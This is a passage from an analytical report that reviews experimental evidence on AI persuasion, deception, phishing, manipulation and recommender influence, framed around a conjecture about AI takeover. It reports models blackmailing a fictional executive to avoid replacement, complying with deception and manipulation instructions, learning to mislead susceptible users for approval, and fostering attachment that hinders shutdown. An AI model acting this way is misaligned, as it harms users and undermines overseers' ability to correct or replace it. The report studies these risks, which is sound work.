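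Instructions to the model made more difference than the audience's judgement. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its success in promoting conspiracy theories fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while its success in arguing against them hardly changed. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. When it did promote the theory, it was still less persuasive than without the instruction, presumably because a false theory has fewer true facts in its favour.

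Some newer models behave as if they already had such an instruction, and others do not. The fourth experiment gave four leading models permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied and raised belief by between 16 and 23 points. About 41 per cent of Claude's claims in these conversations were false, as were more than 80 per cent of Gemini's and Grok's. A developer can evidently build a powerful model that resists this use, but that protection comes from the model's training and would help little if the model itself had a reason to mislead.

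Correction worked well, at least when it was immediate. After the first experiment, an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, and belief fell to almost 6 points below where it had started. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while the case for it produced much smaller increases that might have been due to chance. Beliefs that people keep to themselves spread less, though they can still affect what a person does alone.

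Telling a model to be truthful did not remove its ability to mislead. Even in the ordinary conversations, most of the claims supporting the theories were accurate, and the model persuaded people partly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory still rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. A listener could therefore have checked every claim, found it true, and still ended up with a false belief.

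## Deception, pressure and emotional attachment

Baum's "social manipulation" also covers influence that doesn't work by giving people reasons they can examine, such as a false identity, a threat or a friendship with a hidden purpose. In studying these, it helps to separate a model's ability to manipulate, which is how often it succeeds when it tries, from its propensity, which is how often it tries in a given situation and with given instructions. A model could be high in one and low in the other. In Baum's formula, ability contributes to P<sub>T</sub>, the probability that a system could take over, while propensity mainly affects P<sub>K</sub>, the probability that it would. The persuasion experiments tested ability almost entirely, since the researchers told the models to persuade.

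### Deception

Language models make many false statements by accident. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that can produce true statements but produces false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them. A model could learn to do this from the many examples of deception in its training text or from fine-tuning that rewarded deceptive answers, or it could be following a prompt. Jones and Bergen add that models do not face the social and emotional consequences that discourage people from lying.

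The CAPTCHA episode and the game with a secret killer showed little about how people respond to a model's lies in everyday life. A more realistic test came from research on romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals spend weeks befriending or courting someone by text message and then steer them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told volunteers they were joining a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, without knowing that one was a language model. The researchers instructed the model, usually Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to deny being an AI. Its instant, flawless and rather long replies would have given it away, so they built software that added delays and typing errors, kept a summary of each day's conversation, and restarted the chat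 after a long silence.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, to imitate the point when a scammer introduces the investment platform. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46 per cent (about ten) installed the app when the model asked, and 18 per cent (about four) when the human asked. The volunteers also reported more emotional trust in the model than in the human. Some briefly doubted that the model was human, usually because it seemed to know so much.

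The trial is better evidence that a model can pass as a person for a week than that it can beat a professional scammer. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the model recommended a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool.

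Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam organisations, most of them trafficking survivors. All 34 interviewees asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff did the scripted work of finding victims and winning their trust, which a model could plausibly take over. The interviewees had not seen a model do this work from start to finish. Trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model, and the organisations reserved the final step, getting the victim to hand over large sums, for their most skilled people because they thought it too important to leave to anyone else.

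### Phishing

Phishing emails trick people into opening a link or entering a password. They suit experiments because researchers can send them to volunteers and count the clicks.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports a test on 112 people in which emails written by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30 to 44 per cent of recipients, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails built with the V-Triad, a human-designed method for making a message seem credible and relevant. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) reports no such gap in a large organisation. About 10 per cent of people there clicked on the human-written emails, and the model-written ones did about equally well overall. The cover story mattered far more than whether a person or a model wrote the email. Among the human-written emails, 19 per cent of recipients clicked when the message seemed to come from their supervisor,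 and under 1 per cent clicked when it was an ordinary phishing email.

By late 2024, a language model could carry out spear phishing without human help. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searched the web for each target, compiled a profile and wrote a personal email. It was tested on 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. Of those sent the automated emails, 54 per cent clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts. Human help with the automated emails raised this only to 56 per cent, and ordinary spam drew 12 per cent.

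With about 25 people in each group, chance could easily hide a 20-point gap in either direction. The emails also differed in content, since the tool wrote about each recipient's own projects and acquaintances, while the experts sent everyone in their group the same offer of a research collaboration. An expert who had researched each person might have done better, but would have needed much more time. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large, so a model could be valuable to an attacker even if its emails were never better than a person's.

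For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 model-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11 per cent) clicked on one. The study had no human-written emails for comparison. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. Click rates vary so much with the recipients and the cover story that the difference between 11 per cent here and 54 per cent in the earlier trial is not evidence of a change in the models.

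Personal details seem to help more in phishing than in political argument, where they added less than a point on average. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 working Americans to judge emails that GPT-4o had written using four levels of personal information. The lowest level included only the person's workplace, and the highest added a colleague's name and a shared project. With each step up, the odds that people said they would click rose by 28 per cent, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Participants knew that every email was fake, so their answers may not match what they would do with a real inbox.

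The participants' explanations suggest that details such as the recipient's job and a colleague's name matter in an email because they are evidence that the sender belongs to the organisation. In a political argument, knowing someone's job helps a model in a different way, by letting it choose reasons that suit them. Wrong or vague details in an email made participants suspicious, since someone who really worked there would get them right.

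Models can also help catch these messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails in Heiding and colleagues' tests. It raised no false alarms, but the tests included only 18 legitimate emails.

### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

People who ask for advice usually assume that the adviser is on their side. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when an AI adviser is not. They gave 233 participants everyday problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a close friend, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful product cost little at first but required a subscription, and one harmful way of coping was self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to GPT-4o for at least ten turns.

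One version of the model had instructions to help the user. Another had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. All three had information about the participant's personality traits. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the best one.

| Decision and direction of change | Neutral model | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of strategies |
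|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Most participants thought the manipulative models had been helpful. In the financial problems, 13 per cent of those who talked to the model with only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29 per cent of those whose model also had the list of strategies. The figures for emotional problems were 8 and 10 per cent. The researchers had not asked about motives, so more people may have noticed such signs without mentioning them.

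These effects are large, but the stakes were low. Participants made hypothetical choices for an imaginary user with an imaginary budget. The products had no brand names and participants could not look them up, so the model was almost their only source of further information. Part of the gap also comes from the neutral model's good advice, which the other groups did not get. The results show that people are susceptible to manipulation, but not that a language model exploits this better than a dishonest salesperson would, because no human adviser with a hidden goal took part.

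The list of strategies made almost no difference, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough. But even the prompt for their simpler manipulative model awarded points for steering people towards harm and told the model to consider the vulnerabilities that went with each person's personality.

Akbulut and colleagues measured the use of manipulative tactics separately from their success. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade participants to favour one side of a policy question, one of two investment funds or one of two food supplements. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in both conditions. They told it to use manipulative tactics in one, and not to deceive or invent misinformation in the other. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

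Another language model then searched the replies about policy for eight tactics, such as false urgency, appeals to guilt and maligning other people. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini had been told to use them and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini had not. The second figure is more relevant to takeover, because in that case Gemini had a goal and chose its own means.

The version instructed to manipulate did so more than three times as much as the other version but was little more successful. On policy topics, both versions changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, with no significant difference between the two. In the finance experiments, people who talked to either version were more willing than the control group to stake a small bonus on their chosen fund. The instruction to manipulate helped only to strengthen views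 that people already leaned towards. The instruction mattered more for health, where the manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than either the other version or the cards. The version without the instruction was worse than the cards at strengthening existing health preferences.

Some tactics may even have put people off. Participants were less likely to do what the model was steering them toward when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned others or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings. The tactics were not randomly assigned, though, and the model may have turned to fear and guilt when a participant was already resisting.

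Both studies suggest that a model with a hidden goal can influence people mostly through ordinary, helpful-sounding conversation, so scanning its messages for threats and guilt trips may not reveal the manipulation. Much of the effect may also have come from one-sided argument.

### Pressure and threats

Pressure works by making refusal harmful or unpleasant for the target. Blackmail is an extreme case, in which the target may know exactly what is happening and still comply. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models would use blackmail. In the main scenario, a model had a goal and managed email at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent.

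These figures show how inclined the models were to blackmail under unusual conditions. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal and given it access to the compromising information, and it reported no sign of such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real (55 per cent) than when it wrote that it was probably being tested (7 per cent). The tests may therefore understate what models would do outside them, though what a model writes about its situation does not always reveal why it acted as it did. The simulations did not measure whether the blackmail would work, because the executive was fictional and no real person had to decide whether to give in, call the police or switch the system off.

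The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described a case in August 2026 in which an AI agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The agent used several fake identities, but the maintainer refused. Refusing feels unreasonable when several apparent strangers want the same thing, and a model can easily play all of them. But a maintainer can judge code by reading it, however many people ask for it to be accepted. The case illustrates a defence that does not depend on recognising the manipulation, though one refusal is not enough to estimate a success rate.

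Some tests do not measure the target's reaction. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, instructed models to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to abducting people for ransom. They counted only whether the model made an attempt (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*). This avoids exposing anyone to the material, and an attempt that fails on one listener might still work on another. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, tried in about 30 per cent of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused between 10 and 40 per cent of the time on clearly harmful topics, and almost never after the researchers had fine-tuned it on harmful examples.

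One of the six topic categories was "undermining control", with statements such as "You should grant me root access to the system", which is close to what an AI system would try to get from its supervisors in a takeover. But the test measures whether a model complies when a user asks it to persuade. A model might comply with every such request and never attempt anything similar unprompted. Willingness can also change quickly. After FAR.AI told Google of its results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 points less willing to argue for the most extreme positions.

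### Flattery and attachment

Training that rewards the answers people prefer can also reward flattery, since people tend to like agreement and praise, and it can lead to worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rated harmful answers highly. The models learned to give those users harmful answers, in one case encouraging a recovering addict to take drugs. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and still treated everyone else properly.

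Conversations contain clues about the user, so if some users reward harmful answers and others punish them, the model scores highest by telling the two groups apart. Someone checking a random sample of conversations would mostly see good behaviour. However, the users in this experiment were language models, and the researchers designed the susceptible ones to reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows that such training can reward this behaviour, but not how often real users would reward it.

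In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. Participants also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave some flattery in.

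Attentiveness can attract people in a similar way. In the romance-baiting trial, participants sent between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages to the model and the rest to the human. One participant called the model "a very good listener", and another said that talking to it was "almost addictive". Unlike a human partner, who has other things to do, a model can answer at any hour, recall the previous day's conversation and stay attentive for as long as the person wants to talk. For some people, this attention may matter more than anything the model says.

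OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which is about 1.2 million people out of some 800 million. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested, and some described losing a friend or partner. Within days, the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI permanently withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

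The episode is relevant to takeover because users objected to the withdrawal of GPT-4o and its developer gave way, at least for a time. There is no evidence that GPT-4o sought this loyalty or helped organise the protests, and some of the complaints were about writing style or disrupted work. But attachment of this kind could make a system harder to shut down even if the system has no plan to prevent it. Attachment also lasts longer than the effect of a single persuasive conversation, because the person keeps using the system.

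### Whether the evidence is as strong as for persuasion

The evidence on deception, pressure and emotional attachment is weaker than the evidence on persuasion, and more research will only partly fix this. Researchers can ethically change someone's view of a tax policy for a short time, but they cannot blackmail volunteers or take their savings, so they use imaginary purchases, invented supplements, harmless apps and fictional executives. How people respond to manipulation when they have a lot to lose is still largely a guess. It may be less effective because people take more care, or more effective because fear and affection are stronger outside a laboratory.

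The human opponents in these trials were also easier to beat than those in the 2026 comparison of persuasion, which included champion debaters and professional canvassers. The nearest equivalents here are one email by phishing experts and a week of chat with briefly trained recruits. On this evidence, language models are about as good as competent people at phishing, and far cheaper. Nobody has tested them against an experienced con artist. The trials give some further support to part (a) of Baum's conjecture, that social manipulation is a relative strength of language models, but much less than the persuasion experiments do. They provide no evidence on part (b), because none of them compared a language model with another kind of AI.

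Evidence that models can manipulate people and evidence that they are inclined to do so also tend to come from different studies. Phishing trials measure real clicks, but a person requested every email. In the blackmail simulations, the model itself chose to make the threat, but its target was fictional. A takeover attempt would require a system that both decides to manipulate people and succeeds against those who could stop it. Akbulut and colleagues' condition with a covert goal and no instruction to manipulate comes closest to testing this, but the researchers supplied the goal.

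Records of actual crimes might fill some of these gaps. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but finds little systematic data on how common or serious it is. Such data may also miss the most successful deceptions, because victims who don't notice them can't report them.

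## Other AI methods of influencing people

Software influenced what people read and bought long before chatbots could hold a conversation. Part (b) of Baum's conjecture, that language models are better at social manipulation than other AI methods, therefore depends on how well the older methods work. Direct comparisons are rare, so most of the evidence comes from separate experiments on social media feeds, political adverts and a debating machine that IBM built in the 2010s.

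### How a recommender system ranks posts

A recommender system starts with a pool of candidate posts from accounts the user does and doesn't follow. It uses the past behaviour of this user and similar users to predict how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or keep watching each post. It multiplies each prediction by a weight chosen by the company, adds up the results for each post and puts the post with the highest total at the top. Platforms rank largely by this kind of predicted engagement, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

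The table ranks three posts for one user, using invented numbers. A like counts for 1 point, a reply for 5 and a share for 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry post about a rival party | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Report on the council budget | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

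The angry post comes first because people argue with it and share it, even though the user is much more likely to like the photo. The calculation does not take politics into account.

The user then reacts to the feed, and the system learns from those reactions. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which this loop pushes audiences towards more extreme material, though a model can only show that this is possible.

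A recommender is limited as a tool of influence because it can promote only posts that somebody has written and cannot reply when a reader disagrees. It also predicts what people will do on the platform, which is an imperfect guide to what they believe. But whoever controls its weights can change what millions of people see without first getting them to start a conversation.

### Whether a recommender could learn to change its users

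A recommender system rewarded for clicks over a longer period might show someone an article they will probably ignore, if it makes them more likely to click on later recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A system rewarded only for the next click has no incentive to do it. They argue that a recommendation can change a user's opinions, which affect later clicks and therefore the reward. The system has no direct record of anyone's opinions, but it can still learn that certain sequences of articles tend to bring more clicks.

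They tested the idea on simulated users who received 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other sources. They also assumed in the simulation, based on studies of social media, that articles from the opposing side make people more attached to their own.

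Tampering could increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that showing eight right-wing articles first raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones to 75 per cent, the highest the simulation allowed. Those eight would earn only 0.8 clicks on average, but the remaining 22 left-wing articles would earn 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action, and it learned this kind of strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions, then showed mostly right-wing articles for a quarter and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already preferred, because nothing it showed them changed their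 opinions. The pattern also appeared with simulated users it had not been trained on.

The simulation shows that a learning system can discover and exploit a weakness that the researchers put there. It does not show that real people have that weakness, or that a platform could profit much from it. A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck to whichever source had earned the most clicks per article, collected similar rewards. (Its random phase would have polarised some users by accident, so it was not entirely free of the effect either.)

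Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make a more general version of this argument in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them, so a system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to move people towards the easier ones. In their simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. A recommender that considered only the next choice did this too, but less, so removing the long-term reward would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

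Carroll and colleagues suggest that, before deploying a new recommender, designers use a model trained on past behaviour to predict how it would change its users. Designers could then compare those changes with how the same people's preferences would probably develop under random recommendations, and penalise large differences. Deciding which changes are harmless is difficult, since people's tastes also change for good reasons.

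Recommenders have an incentive to manipulate users' preferences, but it remains unproven that they do so outside simulation. Both papers report that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun using reinforcement learning in their recommenders. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Evidence that a feed changes people would not be enough to prove manipulation, because under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a system exploits tampering only if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if its recommendations could not affect preferences. Outsiders can hardly test that without access to a platform's training process.

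In the closest experimental parallel, language models learned to flatter or mislead susceptible users when training rewarded user approval, though those users were also simulated.

### What changing a feed does to people

Field experiments can measure how much social media feeds influence people. The largest early ones took place during the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), users who saw the newest posts first, instead of the algorithm's selection, spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 users in which reducing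 content from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

Even leaving the platforms altogether had limited effects. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) found that leaving reduced political participation, but mainly online.

Later experiments did find effects on attitudes. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the feeds of 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered posts as they loaded, so the researchers did not need the company's help. A language model identified posts expressing partisan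 hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some people and added more of them for others.

After a week, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, with the confidence interval for the warming running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones, which complicates the common belief that engagement ranking favours hostility.

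Stray and colleagues ran a similar six-month experiment with 9,386 people, testing five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Some rankings promoted posts that showed, for example, curiosity or compassion, and another added news from a range of credible sources. Together they reduced an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, and narrowed the gap in people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. Six months had no larger effect than Piccardi and colleagues' single week, although the rankings and measures differed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones saw the ordinary feeds there.

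An experiment with a different design may explain why the 2020 studies found so little. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. The experiment therefore switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

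Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved political opinions to the right. Of the people who switched, 25.2 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

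Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. If so, switching off a feed for a few weeks, as the 2020 studies did, cannot show the effects of years of earlier exposure. Another possible explanation is that people who change a default setting react differently from those who don't. Only 24 per cent of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default.

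X's feed influenced opinions, though no one has shown that its designers intended this. The two browser-extension studies are closer to deliberate influence, since the researchers chose rankings for their likely effect on hostility. The rankings shifted feelings in the intended direction, but only slightly.

### Targeted advertising

An advertiser can write the message and choose who receives it. It might give the platform a list of supporters to match with accounts, target people who have visited its website, or ask for a "lookalike" audience of users who resemble either group. The platform then decides which advert to show to whom, typically based on what advertisers will pay and how it predicts each user will respond. Unlike someone who only adjusts a feed, an advertiser can promote almost anything the platform allows, but each display costs money and the advert cannot answer questions.

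The strongest evidence on political adverts suggests that their effects are small. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. It removed all political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. This had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. For Trump's favourability, the results rule out effects larger than 0.024 standard deviations.

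The way campaigns used the adverts helps explain this. Facebook users in the control group saw a political advert about 23 times a week on average, and 62 per cent of those displays used data the advertiser had supplied. But campaigns mostly aimed presidential adverts at their own supporters, and 46 per cent of the displays were for fundraising, compared with 26 per cent for persuasion. Allcott and colleagues also note that adverts might have more effect earlier in a campaign, or in an election with less news coverage.

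An effect too small to detect in an individual can still be worth paying for. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, $1,000 of additional social media advertising produced at most 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Earlier research had estimated about 6 votes per $1,000 for television. Because the social media figure is an upper limit, it shows that online adverts could have been good value, but not that they did better than television.

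An average across all users might also hide larger effects on the people a campaign is most meant to influence. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, studied adverts that discouraged people from voting in 2016. In one, Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as an African American group and urged a boycott of the election. The agency targeted Facebook users with interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." The researchers recorded the adverts that about 13,500 Americans saw and compared them with official voting records. Non-white voters in mostly non-white counties of battleground states received a disproportionate share of the adverts that discouraged voting, and people who saw them were 1.86 per cent less likely to vote than similar people who did not.

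Kim and colleagues argue that this comparison is fairly safe because users don't choose which adverts they see. However, advertisers decide whom to target, and a campaign trying to suppress turnout might well pick people who were already unsure whether to vote. The researchers adjusted for 35 characteristics, but could not adjust for information that only the advertisers had. Since nobody assigned the adverts at random, this is weaker evidence than the removal experiment, and the effect it suggests is still modest.

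### Project Debater

IBM's Project Debater, which first debated in public in 2018, comes closest to doing what a language model does, but with different methods. Before a debate, it searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that made a claim or offered evidence on the topic, and classified each by the side it supported. It also drew on a library of arguments that apply to many topics, such as that banning something creates a black market. Another component removed repetition, grouped the remaining points by theme and arranged them into a speech.

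Rebuttal was harder. The system prepared a list of points that its opponent might make, converted the opponent's speech to text and looked for matches. When it found one, it gave the reply it had prepared. An objection that was not on the list could leave it with little to say.

In February 2019, Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, in front of a live audience. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare. Support for subsidies fell from 79 to 62 per cent of the audience during the debate, and opposition rose from 13 to 30 per cent, so Natarajan won. One debate is weak evidence, and Project Debater had much more support to lose than to gain because most of the audience already agreed with it. More of the audience said that Project Debater had added to their knowledge than said so of Natarajan. Today's language models seem to persuade people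 largely by supplying information, but that was not enough for Project Debater to win this debate.

IBM's researchers later compared Project Debater's opening speeches with those of human experts and other automatic systems, including some built on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The experts did best, but Project Debater beat the other systems. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a language model and another AI method of persuasion. Language models have since overtaken Project Debater in practice, because current ones can match or beat champion debaters in writing, on almost any topic and without a separate component for each step. But nobody has tested Project Debater against these newer models, and its debates were spoken rather than written.

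### Synthetic voice and video

A voice-cloning program uses a recording of someone speaking to produce audio of that person apparently reading a given text. Similar programs can put a person's face in a video. Neither requires an understanding of what the words mean or why anyone would believe them. They are best thought of as ways to deliver a message, which could be written by a criminal, a campaign or a language model.

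A message can be more convincing when it comes by voice or video, because people trust voices and faces they know. In early 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about HK$200 million (roughly US$25 million) of his employer's money after a video call in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were fakes. He had been suspicious of an earlier message, but seeing familiar faces reassured him. Police believed the criminals had prepared the footage in advance, in which case the fakes gave instructions without holding a real conversation.

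Cases like this show that the method can work, but they do not show how often it does, because failed attempts rarely make the news. However good the imitation is, a worker can expose the fraud by calling the supposed caller back on a known number. A language model that supplied the words live could answer questions during the call, but it would not help once the worker reached the real executive.

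### How the methods compare

| Method | Reach | Measured effect | Can it answer objections? | Can it pursue any goal? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model in conversation | People willing to talk to it | Up to about 14 points on a policy question, mostly gone within months | Yes | Yes, unless its training makes it refuse | What the person writes; personal details add little in political argument |
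| Recommender system | Everyone who uses the platform | About 2 degrees in feelings towards the other party after a week of altered feeds | No | Only with suitable posts and control of the ranking | Extensive records of user behaviour |
| Targeted advertising | Anyone the advertiser can pay to reach | None detected from six weeks of US political adverts | No | Yes, within the platform's rules | Contact lists, browsing records or profiles |
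| Project Debater | The audience of a debate | Lost a live debate to a champion | Partly, if it had anticipated them | No, it could only argue a side of a suitable topic | A newspaper archive and a library of arguments |
| Synthetic voice or video | Anyone with a phone or screen | Individual frauds, with no success rate | Only if someone or something supplies the words | Yes, it carries any message | Recordings of the person it imitates |

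The numbers in the third column are not a sound basis for ranking the methods, because some measure agreement with a policy and others measure warmth towards a party. Neither translates directly into votes. The amount of exposure also differed greatly. The persuasion experiments measured opinions straight after one long conversation, whereas the advertising study measured the combined effect of many brief views over six weeks, and most of those adverts were not meant to change anyone's mind. People also had firmer opinions about Trump and Biden than about most of the policy proposals.

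The comparison also depends on how many people each method reaches. A language model that moved 100,000 people by 10 points each would produce a total change of one million points. A feed that moved 100 million people by 0.05 points each would produce five million, even though the effect per person would be too small for an experiment of the usual size to detect. Adding up points is crude, but it shows that a weak method with a huge audience can matter more in an election than a strong one that few people use. When the aim is to get one particular engineer to hand over a password, the strength of the effect on that person matters more than the size of the audience.

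Language models seem better than other AI methods at influencing a specific person towards a specific end, because they can respond to what that person says and pursue almost any goal. There is no good evidence that they are better at influencing whole populations. Recommender systems already have a large audience, including people who would never agree to discuss politics with a machine.

### Combining a recommender with a language model

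The methods can be combined, and language models already work inside recommenders. Before they were available, it was easy to rank posts by clicks but difficult to rank them by something like "challenges political stereotypes". Stray and colleagues ranked posts this way by having GPT-4o classify them, and Piccardi and colleagues had a model score each political post against eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude. An operator can now describe the material to promote in ordinary words, which makes it easier to use a recommender for arbitrary goals. The same technique could promote hostility as easily as reduce it, as Piccardi and colleagues showed with a group who saw more hostile posts.

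A recommender or advertising system could also find people for a language model to talk to. The model would write several versions of an advert, and the platform would show them to people resembling those who had responded before. Anyone who clicked would enter a conversation with the model, which could answer objections and ask for a donation, a signature or a login. The targeting system would use the results to learn which people the conversations worked on. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary from a British defence and security think tank, warns that chatbots connected to other software can already analyse audiences, write targeted content and distribute it, tasks that communications firms and marketers used to share. This is a judgement about what the technology allows, and the commentary does not measure how well such a system works.

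Combining a recommender with a language model would make up for a weakness in each, because the recommender cannot answer the people it reaches and the language model has to wait for people to come to it. Most of the audience would still never get to the model. If an advert reached a million people and one in a hundred clicked, the model would have 10,000 conversations, many of them with people who already agreed. People could also leave after the first reply.

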